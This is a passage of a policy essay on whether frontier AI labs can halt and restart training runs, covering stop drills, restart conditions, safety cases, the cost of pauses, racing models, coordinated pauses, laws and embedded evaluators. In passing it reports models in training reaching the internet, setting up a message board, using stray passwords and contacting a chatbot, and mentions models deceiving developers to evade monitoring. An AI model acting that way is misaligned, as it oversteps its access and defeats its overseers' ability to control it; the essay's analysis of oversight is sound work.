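Perez found that most agents lacked a technical means of stopping them. In OpenAI's September incident, however, the company could have ended the run at any time in those two and a half hours. A lab that adds better stop controls in response to Perez's study should therefore also check that its staff know who is responsible for using them.

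### Drills

The most direct way for a lab to find out how long a stop takes is to practice one. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the State Department still runs regular exercises in which staff try to deliver a simulated warning in under ten minutes through CRITIC, the US system for urgent intelligence. She suggests similar drills for dangerous AI abilities.

The figures showing that CRITIC's delivery times fell to under an hour in its first year come from a declassified CIA report, and the CIA had some interest in the system looking good. They also measure only how fast a message arrived. At a lab, a warning could reach the chief executive in ten minutes and the job could still run all night because nobody acted on it until morning. A lab's drill should therefore run from a planted problem to a halted job, with separate times for noticing, deciding and halting.

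The lab should test its stop procedure by halting a small, real job. This can reveal problems that a written plan would miss, such as that the job's owner has left the company or that the last usable checkpoint is two days old. The test should include restarting the job, because people will hesitate to stop anything they aren't sure they can start again.

Drills also let a lab partly measure how reliably and quickly it notices problems, because it knows when it planted each one. Suppose it plants 20 problems and its staff and monitors find 18 within an hour. That is a 90% success rate, but with so few attempts the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. The planted problems will also resemble ones the lab already knows about, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would notice a new kind of failure.

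OpenAI's first safety framework, published in 2023, included "safety drills" to test how the company's culture would hold up in an emergency. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* welcomed them at the time. After the September incident, a useful drill for OpenAI would require staff to work out whether the automatic system is going to act.

### Three conditions for restarting

On Monday the run is still halted, and the team wants it back. The company could have set one of three conditions.

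| Condition | The run restarts when | What this deals with | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Monday comes | Nothing, unless people use the time to investigate | Nobody has found the cause by then |
| A repaired fault | Engineers have removed the password, and the model behaves when they replay the situation | This fault and close relatives | The model finds another password |
| A full safety case | Reviewers accept an argument that the run is acceptably safe | Also faults that nobody has seen yet, if the argument is sound | Nobody can make the argument, or reviewers accept a weak one |

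A date is a poor condition for resuming because waiting doesn't fix whatever caused the halt. But a date is easy to announce, and idle staff can plan around it. It is also useful as a minimum length for the halt, or as the day when someone has to review it so that people don't forget it.

Labs have mostly restarted after repairing a fault. Replaying earlier failures, as OpenAI did for its long-running model, is a fair test of a repair, and engineers can do it in days. But OpenAI's repairs in early July didn't prevent its agents from setting up a new message board.

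Repairing the model can also backfire. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that hasty patches can reinforce bad behaviour, for instance by teaching a model to deceive. If developers penalise the model whenever they catch it using a stray password, it may learn to avoid getting caught. Developers can instead go back to a checkpoint from before the problem, as Anthropic did in February 2026. According to Mediafax, OpenAI went further in September. It decided not to resume training the model that had contacted the chatbot, and planned a new run with extra alignment measures and tests. A new run costs more, but developers don't have to judge whether they have trained the behaviour out.

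A full safety case demands the most, because the team has to argue that the whole activity is acceptably safe, not just that one fault is gone. The idea of requiring one for training as well as release goes back at least to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which argued that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. The documentation that OpenAI proposed in September for frontier RL runs would ideally amount to a safety case, with sections on technical safeguards, how staff operate them, and the investigation of earlier incidents.

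Hastings-Woodhouse would make safety cases routine. Her government project would need one at several checkpoints, and the board would have to approve each by a supermajority. She lists four possible checkpoints:

1. before pretraining begins
2. after pretraining, before further training such as RL
3. before internal deployment
4. whenever the model is to get access to more systems, data or computing power

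If resuming a project requires a two-thirds vote of a nine-member board, four doubtful members can keep it halted. A tie or an unclear decision would also leave it halted, whereas in an ordinary company work usually continues when a decision is unclear.

None of the four checkpoints falls in the middle of an RL run, where several of the problems in 2026 began. OpenAI's proposal covers that period better because it applies to continuing a run as well as starting one. OpenAI also now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release, according to its November account of how it manages risk. The two approaches would work well together, but a board can't vote on every extra permission, so someone would have to decide which ones are large enough to need a vote.

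### Whether a convincing safety case is possible yet

The obvious objection is that nobody knows how to write a safety case for an AI model. Nuclear engineers know how often pumps and valves fail, and can combine those rates to show that a reactor design should suffer a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years, a standard Hastings-Woodhouse cites from the US regulator. Nobody has comparable failure rates for a new model.

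Testing can't easily rule out rare failures. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one session out of every 10,000. A lab that runs 10,000 test sessions has a 37% chance of seeing nothing wrong. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 sessions without a failure, and even that rate would allow up to 100 failures in a million sessions of real use. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as elsewhere, which OpenAI has warned against taking for granted.

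Hastings-Woodhouse accepts most of this objection. She thinks that full safety cases for models much more advanced than today's are not yet possible, and that developers may be able to train such models before anyone can show they are safe. She still wants the national project to require them, and concludes that "pauses are likely to be necessary". A company executive might say this amounts to a ban. The national project would have no domestic rival, but a company that adopted the same rule might drop it as soon as it became expensive.

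OpenAI takes a softer position, calling safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubts that AI companies can yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity. That is honest, but a safety case that is only an aspiration can't keep a run halted.

The objection is weaker for smaller claims. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) says a safety case only has to cover a system "in a given context". The team on Monday only has to show that two more weeks of training, on machines with no outside connection and no passwords worth stealing, is unlikely to hurt anyone. That argument depends mostly on the machines and much less on the model's goals, so ordinary security engineers can check it.

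A safety case can still be wrong. OpenAI was wrong about its research systems in August, and a safety case written then might well have persuaded its reviewers. But it would have had to state that models in training could not reach the internet, and the events of 20 September would have disproved that in an afternoon. Staff would then have had a clear reason to stop the run at once, and might have done so in less than two and a half hours.

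A partial safety case is worth having, provided that each claim in it is specific enough to be proved false and the lab stops the run if one is. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants each case to include an emergency plan, as US nuclear plants must have before they can operate. For a training run, the plan would list the jobs, the order in which to halt them and the results of the last drill. For steps that a lab can't reverse, such as letting outsiders download a model, a partial case doesn't seem to be enough, because stopping afterwards wouldn't help.

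In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz similarly says he doesn't know whether OpenAI's guidelines would be enough, but thinks that fully implementing "the real versions" would put the company far ahead of current practice.

It matters whether the safety cases are real ones. In September, OpenAI described full safety cases as something it was still working towards. Six weeks later, it said that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case (Raj, 2026, *Stopped in 35 secs*). OpenAI may have made fast progress, or it may be using the term for a much simpler document. The simpler document is more likely if reviewers approve dozens of these a week.

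## Bearing the cost of a pause

A team that needs a convincing safety case before it restarts may wait for months. While it waits, computing capacity sits idle, revenue comes late, staff leave, investors lose confidence, and the lab's lead over its rivals shrinks. Some of these losses are smaller than they look, and a lab can prepare for most of them.

### What two weeks cost

Suppose a lab spends $30 billion a year on computing, and a pause idles a quarter of that capacity for two weeks. The idle capacity is worth:

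$30 billion × 1/4 × 2/52 ≈ $288 million

If engineers can move other useful work onto half of the idle chips, the loss falls from $288 million to $144 million. Even the full loss is only about 1% of the lab's yearly computing budget.

The lab has much less lead to spare. If it is 90 days ahead of its nearest rival, and the rival keeps its usual pace, a 14-day halt uses up about 16% of the lead. This is close to the worst case, because it assumes the lab makes no progress even though three-quarters of its computers are still running.

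| Length of pause | Idle computing | With half of it reused | Share of a 90-day lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | $288 million | $144 million | 16% |
| 6 weeks | $865 million | $433 million | 47% |
| 13 weeks | $1.9 billion | $940 million | All of it |

These sums are realistic for the largest labs. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* quotes Anthropic as saying it agreed to pay SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, about $3.1 billion a month once all the promised computing capacity arrives. Leaving a quarter of that capacity idle for two weeks would waste about $360 million.

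Delayed revenue is harder to estimate. A pause in training doesn't stop customers from paying for existing models, but it can delay the next one, and new models earn most of the money. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, models less than six months old brought in over 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the quarter before it filed to go public. If a model would normally sell well for 26 weeks before a better one replaces it, releasing it two weeks late loses the lab about 8% of that period, assuming the replacement arrives on time.

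The safeguards that a lab adds during a pause can cost more than the pause. In August 2026 OpenAI said that its expanded monitoring costs about 20% as much as the inference (running a model to get its output) that it covers. If the invented lab monitored $5 billion of inference a year, the monitoring would cost $1 billion, as much as the lab would lose by idling a quarter of its computers for seven weeks. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI did not disclose what share of its computing it monitors, so outsiders can't calculate the total cost. A spokesperson said that the company would not pass the cost on to customers.

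### Preparing to pay

Most frontier labs publish little about their finances, but Anthropic had to disclose a good deal in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October to inform investors before going public. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June. It raised another $81 billion from the listing in November.

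This is more than enough for a short pause. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* puts the company's computing and infrastructure costs for the first half of 2026 at $8.9 billion. Those costs are rising fast, but the June reserves alone would cover the full SpaceXAI bill for about three and a half years, and customers would keep paying during a pause.

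A long pause would be much riskier, because Anthropic has promised to buy far more computing than it can pay for out of savings. Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal report that puts its cloud agreements at around $450 billion over seven to ten years, most of which it can't cancel. Other estimates range from $417 billion to $807 billion, depending on whether they include spending Anthropic hasn't firmly committed to. Its customers, however, can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Anthropic acknowledges in the filing that slower growth could leave it short of cash and more likely to default, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. A two-week pause wouldn't cause that, but a year without a competitive new model might.

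A lab could reduce this risk by paying suppliers for the right to postpone deliveries or to sublet capacity it isn't using. Suppose suppliers charged the invented lab an extra 2% on a quarter of its computing, or $150 million a year, for the right to hand that capacity back during a pause. The lab would break even if it paused for two weeks about once every two years. Suppliers may refuse these terms while chips are scarce, but the lab should then find it easy to sublet.

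Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), relay two cheaper precautions: planning how to use idle computers for other projects, and not promising release dates. But the first can undermine the pause. They warn that if developers spend a pause improving their methods on smaller models, ability may jump suddenly when the large runs resume. Some safety techniques also make models more capable. A lab should therefore decide beforehand which work may use the idle chips. Serving customers and replaying old incidents seem safe enough, but improving the method for the halted run does not.

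A lab needs a similar plan for idle staff. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that over 100 employees moved to safety work when Anthropic announced in November that it was delaying its next model. A lab could give every researcher a second job to take up during a pause. It can't plan these jobs in detail, because a security failure and a deceptive model call for different work, but many people's jobs would hardly change, such as those of the staff who keep the servers running.

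A lab needs to warn investors before it pauses a project. Anthropic admits in its IPO filing, Yeni Şafak reports, that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less careful rivals. Anyone who bought shares after reading that will find it harder to claim that a pause surprised them. But Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down in the filing how much it would give up for safety. David Hsu of the Wharton School, quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, objects that the company is asking investors to fund a race while admitting that the technology's abilities could outpace its safety.

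Investors didn't panic when Anthropic announced a delay. On 30 November, 11 days after the listing, the company said it would put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, and its shares rose by 15.9% that day (WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Something else may have caused the rise, and one day's trading is weak evidence of how investors would react to a six-month delay.

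OpenAI may be less able to absorb the cost of a pause. The Next Web reports that the company doesn't expect to make a profit until at least 2030 and has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to infrastructure. It reportedly plans to wait until 2027 to list its shares, so it has not yet had to publish the figures that Anthropic has published.

### Staff who are paid in shares

AI labs pay many of their employees partly in shares, which gives those employees a reason to oppose a pause. An engineer with a salary of $400,000 and shares worth $3 million would lose $300,000, or nine months' pay, if a pause led investors to value the company 10% lower. She may also lose the project she has worked on for a year. A rival that hasn't paused can offer her new shares and the same kind of project.

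If an engineer at a paused lab accepts a rival's job offer, the rival speeds up and the paused lab slows down. Managers know this, so the fear of losing their best engineers can stop them from calling a pause. This fear is reasonable, since OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in November 2023 after Sam Altman was dismissed. His dismissal had put in doubt a planned sale of employees' shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. The employees who signed the letter threatening to leave therefore had a financial reason to sign, though nobody can separate it from loyalty to Altman or anger at the board.

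Employees can have formal power too. Mowshowitz explains that Anthropic's staff hold special voting shares, mostly in proportion to how much of their stock they have pledged to charity. By his reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects directors. Staff who opposed a pause ordered by those directors might therefore be able to fight it without resigning.

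A lab could remedy this by offering staff more of their pay in cash, which keeps its value during a pause, or by buying back shares they already hold. Both options use up some of the reserve that would fund the pause. Cash pay also makes it easier for employees to leave, because shares often take several years to receive in full. A bonus for staff who are still there on a fixed date after the pause begins would help retain them, provided the date doesn't depend on when the pause ends.

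Other remedies address the disruption of a pause more than its financial cost. Managers can warn staff early that a pause is likely, offer long paid leave to people who have nothing to do during it, and gradually raise the share of safety work as models become more dangerous. A lab that already has half its researchers working on safety has fewer people to reassign than a lab that has only a twentieth.

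The financial argument assumes that a pause lowers the share price, but the same engineer at Anthropic would have gained about $480,000 on 30 November. Her shares would presumably also lose value if her company caused a disaster. The argument is strongest for a long pause at one company while its rivals continue.

### A model of two racing teams

*Racing to the precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models the effect of rivals on teams racing to build a powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*, and otherwise there is a disaster.

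A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 0, the team is as happy for a rival to win safely as to do so itself, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

With two teams that know each other's capability, the result depends on the leader's advantage, *d*. The follower can win only if its own safety is lower than the leader's by more than *d*, so winning is worth just under *s* − *d* to it, where *s* is the leader's safety level. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*) × *s*. The follower will therefore cut its safety and overtake if:

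*s* − *d* > (1 − *e*) × *s*, which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*

To stay ahead, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its advantage (*d*) divided by the level of enmity (*e*), up to a maximum of 1. If its advantage is 0.2 and enmity is total (*e* = 1), it chooses a safety level of 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. If it chose 0.5 instead, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.3, and would prefer a roughly 30% chance of success to certain defeat.

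| Leader's advantage | Chance of disaster, enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 60% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 20% | 0% |

A larger lead makes the race safer because the leader has room to be more cautious. Lower enmity helps because the follower has less reason to take risks. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that extra teams can increase the danger and, more surprisingly, that knowing more about the teams' capabilities can too. If two teams' capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1 and enmity is total, the average chance of disaster is 50% when neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, but 67% when each team knows both. Teams that know they are in a close race cut their safety further.

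The percentages follow from a few strong assumptions and are not forecasts. The most important assumption is that one team wins everything in a single race. The present market looks different. Yeni Şafak notes that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has held the lead for long, and all three have large businesses. The single-winner assumption would become more realistic if AI began to improve itself quickly, because a small lead could then grow. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals unless it achieves this kind of self-improvement.

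Another assumption in the model is that every increase in safety slows a lab down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disputes this with what he calls a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says the companies then take much more interest in these practices. If so, caution can help a lab recruit staff as well as slow it down. He concedes that this works better for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the whole field.

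Total enmity is hard to believe when taken literally, since a disaster would hurt the people at the losing lab too. But the model is still relevant if an executive thinks the rival is so careless that its victory would probably end in disaster, and each lab can sincerely believe this about the other.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic once promised to accept these costs alone. In September 2023, when it was worth about $4 billion, it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In a passage quoted in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, Anthropic acknowledged that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models became too capable for its safeguards. It also promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could support a pause, and to keep existing models available to its partners during one.

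Supporters compared the policy to Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the sirens without steering towards them. One longtime critic recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast. The comparison is useful because it shows that the promise was supposed to matter when the lab was tempted to break it.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026, dropped the promise to pause in cases where the company lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. This is close to the reasoning in the racing model, where a team that chooses more safety than its lead allows loses to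 a less careful rival.

Chris Painter of METR told Time magazine that the change was understandable but a bad sign for the world's readiness. He also worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that caused alarm. Another problem is that Anthropic itself decides whether its lead is significant. Amodei wrote in November that US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the condition for a pause may not often be met. A promise that applies only when a lab has a comfortable lead gives little protection in a close race, when labs are most tempted to cut corners.

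Anthropic would reply that an unkept promise is worse than none, and that it can still pause when it chooses. The November delay gives the second claim some support. Mowshowitz had concluded from the October filing that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did, but about a month later Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January on its own. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if safety progress was unsatisfactory by then.

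He called six weeks "very substantial". He puts the US lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to 12 months, so a six-week delay could use up 12% to 23% of even an unusually large lead. WPXI reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If so, a six-week delay would now forgo about as much progress on those tasks as a 12-week delay would have then.

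The delay is still much weaker than the 2023 pledge. Anthropic chose the length, can end it when it likes, and has not published a standard that the model must meet first. In the same essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because of AI's benefits and because authoritarian states might get ahead. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. That condition is more extreme than the one in the 2023 pledge, which required a pause whenever particular safeguards weren't ready.

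### Pausing together

If the invented lab's rival halts for the same two weeks, the lab still wastes $288 million but keeps its 90-day lead. If the rival halts for only one week, the lab loses seven days of that lead, or about 8%. Staff also have less reason to leave when the obvious alternative employer has paused too. A joint pause can therefore prevent the losses that money can't easily make up for.

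Alaga and Schuett propose a way to organise a coordinated pause. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous abilities. When a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and releasing similar models, restricts access to those already in use, and holds back related research. Other developers hear about the result and do the same. The first developer then investigates and adds safeguards, and work resumes only when the models meet a safety threshold. Alaga and Schuett suggest making this threshold stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

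They compare four versions of the scheme.

| Version | Who checks that labs comply | Who decides when work resumes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers and public pressure | Each developer | One lab can ignore it |
| A contract between developers | The developers | The developers together | A lab can break the contract and pay the penalty |
| One auditor for all | The auditor | The auditor | Labs may not trust one body with so much power |
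| A legal requirement | A regulator | The regulator | Laws take time, and companies may weaken them |

Alaga and Schuett consider the shared auditor particularly promising for the near term and think the law should eventually require pauses. The auditor could tell every developer to stop without the developers having to talk to each other. A joint scheme also creates a new kind of abuse, in which a lab might report a false danger to hold back its competitors if it is leading, or to catch up if it is behind. Alaga and Schuett recommend transparent tests and protection for whistleblowers, but they acknowledge that there was no empirical evidence on how any of this would work.

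Competition law is a serious obstacle to a joint pause. It usually forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back a product, because customers may pay more and get less. Prices for processing text with AI have fallen by 97% since the end of 2024, according to Yeni Şafak, and a long joint pause might slow that fall. Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, and section 1 of the US Sherman Act bans unreasonable restraints of trade. Alaga and Schuett caution that US courts may not accept public benefit as a justification for an anticompetitive agreement.

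Labs could lower the legal risk by making separate promises without discussing them, warning each other about a danger without mentioning a pause, or communicating through an auditor or regulator. They should also avoid fixing prices, sharing commercial secrets or punishing labs that don't take part. Alaga and Schuett are not competition lawyers and leave open whether these steps would be enough. This uncertainty could prevent a pause that the courts would allow, because a cautious company lawyer may advise against it. Anthropic has asked regulators for guidance on what safety cooperation the law permits.

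### The 2026 calls to slow down together

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter from employees of frontier labs, asked governments to help build the means to slow automated AI development. The signatories agreed with each other less than one might assume from how many there were. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's Joshua Achiam did not know what form those means should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred planning to panicking. John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines wanted the labs to design the mechanisms themselves before the US government stepped in.

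In September, Amodei made a more definite proposal. He asked companies to admit embedded evaluators, democratic governments to work with industry on the pace of development, and the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators, which reduces its lead only slightly. His November essay turned the plan into principles for legislation, including speed limits on AI that improves itself and a ban on training or releasing models above certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match.

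OpenAI had also called in September for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. It gave more detail on 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's essay appeared. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits, which could change over time, on how far AI may surpass people. It also proposes a series of capability thresholds that a developer may cross only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. At the first threshold, developers would mainly have to show that they can still monitor their models. OpenAI wrote that it had paused in September "at a real competitive cost" without knowing whether other labs were following comparable standards. The proposal builds on an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published eight days earlier, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

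OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight every time, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. A better model that gives the correct word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and falls fairly smoothly as models grow, so a lab can often predict when a model will reach a threshold.

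A perplexity threshold has serious drawbacks as a shared rule. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that Pachocki admitted labs' scores are hard to compare and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A lab could therefore stay within the threshold while its model became much better at carrying out long tasks. This is likely in RL runs, which train models to act rather than to predict text. OpenAI wants to use other tests alongside perplexity, and the rule would have to rely heavily on them.

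OpenAI has published its own perplexity scores over time to encourage a common measure, but outsiders can't verify them because they come from the company's internal code. Publishing them could also encourage risk-taking, because teams in the racing model take more risks when they know how close the race is. A shared measure helps if labs can use it to confirm that everyone has stopped at a threshold, but without an agreement to stop, it may only show the second-placed lab how close it is to the leader.

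OpenAI's post leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do. Amodei proposes legislation, which would also ease the competition-law problem because labs obeying a regulator don't need a private agreement. But a US law would not bind developers abroad. Yeni Şafak cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that models anyone can download trail the best closed ones by about four months. If the developers of downloadable models kept working, a six-week pause by every leading US lab would close about a third of that gap.

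## Judging from outside whether a lab could stop

A joint pause depends on each lab believing that the others have stopped, and a legal duty to pause is of little use if regulators can't tell whether a lab is able to obey it. People outside a lab can use four kinds of evidence. The table lists them from weakest to strongest, which is also roughly the order from easiest to hardest to get.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show |
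|---|---|---|
| A published policy | What the lab has promised, and whether it later weakens the promise | Whether anyone would carry it out |
| Named people with written powers | Who could order a halt, and who could overrule or dismiss them | Whether they would use the power, and whether staff would obey |
| Records of drills and exceptions | How fast staff halt a planted problem, and how often managers skip a requirement | How people behave when the stop is real and expensive |
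| A real stop that cost the lab something | That the lab gave up something it wanted, at least once | Whether it would do so again on a weaker warning, or for longer |

A policy is easy to write, and twelve companies had published a safety framework by late 2025, so having one hardly distinguishes a lab that could stop from one that couldn't. Some companies also write these documents to satisfy a law. OpenAI says its Frontier Governance Framework is designed to meet "baseline legal requirements". A policy is most useful for later comparison. Without xAI's published draft, outsiders wouldn't know that the company removed thresholds its own model had passed.

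Written powers are more informative, because outsiders can check who appoints the person who holds them and who can overrule that person. Most companies give outsiders little to check. In the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored, the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and seven companies scored nothing for internal audit. A clear power may also go unused. Not For Private Gain (2026) argues that OpenAI's promises to the attorneys general covered decisions about how quickly to resume training after an incident, and that there are early warning signs that the nonprofit isn't exercising enough oversight. The group had only public information, though, and a committee that objected in private would look the same from outside as one that never objected.

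Records of drills and exceptions show what people did. A lab might report that its staff halted 14 of 20 planted problems within an hour, and that managers skipped three required tests in a year. Managers can improve these figures by planting easy problems or not logging exceptions, so the records are much stronger evidence if an outsider chose the problems.

The best evidence that a lab could stop is a real stop that it chose. When Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026, it showed that it could take a model away from every customer. But it withdrew them from everyone because it had no other way to obey a government order barring foreign nationals, so the episode doesn't show what Anthropic would do without an order. A lab can also halt something it was about to drop anyway, so it matters how much the lab gave up by stopping.

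Some invented numbers illustrate how a good policy can be much weaker evidence that a lab could stop a project than a past stop that hurt the lab. Suppose an outsider starts by thinking there is a 50% chance that a lab could stop. If 90% of labs that could stop and 80% of labs that couldn't have a good policy, seeing one raises the chance only to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%. If 40% of labs that could stop and 5% of labs that couldn't have previously stopped a project when doing so hurt them, seeing such a stop raises the chance to 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.05), or about 89%. If the lab has never made such a stop, the chance falls only to about 39%, because many labs that could stop won't yet have had a reason to.

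### What laws and voluntary codes require

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) comes closest to requiring that a lab be able to stop. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. They commit to proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if they have judged its systemic risks (possible large-scale harms) to be acceptable. Perez explains that if they can't, Measure 4.2 commits them to keep the model off the market, restrict it or withdraw it, as necessary. Each signatory judges its own models, so one that wants to continue can decide that the risk is acceptable.

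Signatories of the Code also agree to assign oversight of these risks to a board committee or similar body, and to put at least one senior executive in charge of supporting and monitoring risk management. That executive may not also run research or product development. Someone else, such as a head of internal audit, checks whether the system works. Signatories also agree to let staff challenge decisions, to avoid rewarding excessive risk-taking, and not to retaliate against people who report concerns. The Code suggests that one sign of a healthy risk culture is an anonymous survey in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns. A company could follow all of these sensible rules without ever practising a halt or having anyone on duty at night who can halt a run.

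Article 93 of the AI Act itself gives the European Commission a stronger power, to require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. This power applies to models on the market, not ones still in training or testing.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. In both states, developers must report a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Perez points out that neither law lets anyone interrupt the model during or after such an incident. The bill New York's legislature first passed would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the legislature replaced that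 text in March 2026. Illinois' SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. Outsiders will learn more from these audits about a lab's ability to stop if the auditors ask for records of drills and exceptions as well as the written policy.

Under SB 53, a company's promise to pause may become a legal duty if it is in the company's framework. But the fine for breaking it is at most $1 million per violation, and the invented lab in the previous section wasted $288 million of computing on a two-week pause, so if it cared only about money, it would pay the fine. In the EU, a company that defied the Commission under Article 93 could be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion.

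President Trump and executives of six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. According to Perez, the accord recommends that each company have internal controls, an internal team, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee, but it contains nothing about halting an AI system. A lab could still use the same four layers to check its stop procedures.

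### Seven binding rules out of forty

Perez surveyed forty laws, standards, codes and company policies and found only seven with legally binding provisions that let a public authority order a halt, make a private party carry one out, or require a system to include a means of halting. The seven are the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese measures, two Korean acts and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence.

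Even seven is a generous count for anyone interested in AI labs. The California act qualifies because it requires a provider to revoke a licence within 96 hours if the licensee has modified the system so that it can no longer mark its output as made by AI. China's 2023 measures are mainly about illegal content, but its 2026 measures, on humanlike chatbots, require a provider that discovers a major security threat to limit or stop the service.

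Only the EU act, the older Korean act and the Vietnamese law offer a way to stop a system while it is running. In the EU, the organisation using a risky system must suspend it, and no public authority can press the stop button that the act requires. In Korea, any central government agency may demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people, but Perez doubts that a power held by so many agencies would work in an emergency. He considers Vietnam's the most complete national law. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and state agencies can also require a suspension.

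None of the seven is aimed at a training run inside a lab. The texts that mention delaying development are mostly the companies' own frameworks and the commitments they made in Seoul in 2024, which have no legal force. Perez says his list is probably not exhaustive, and Congress could add to it. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the House in July 2026, would require large developers to maintain the ability to shut a system down and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown. It had not become law when Perez wrote in October.

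### Evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to admit *embedded evaluators*, outside researchers who work inside a lab with access like an employee's. Until then, most outside testers had seen only a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Such tests also miss information about the company that an outsider needs to judge whether it could stop a project, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model and how staff respond to worrying behaviour.

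Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR may publish its findings without approval, and Anthropic can ask for cuts only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of a model's architecture. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks the cuts were justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

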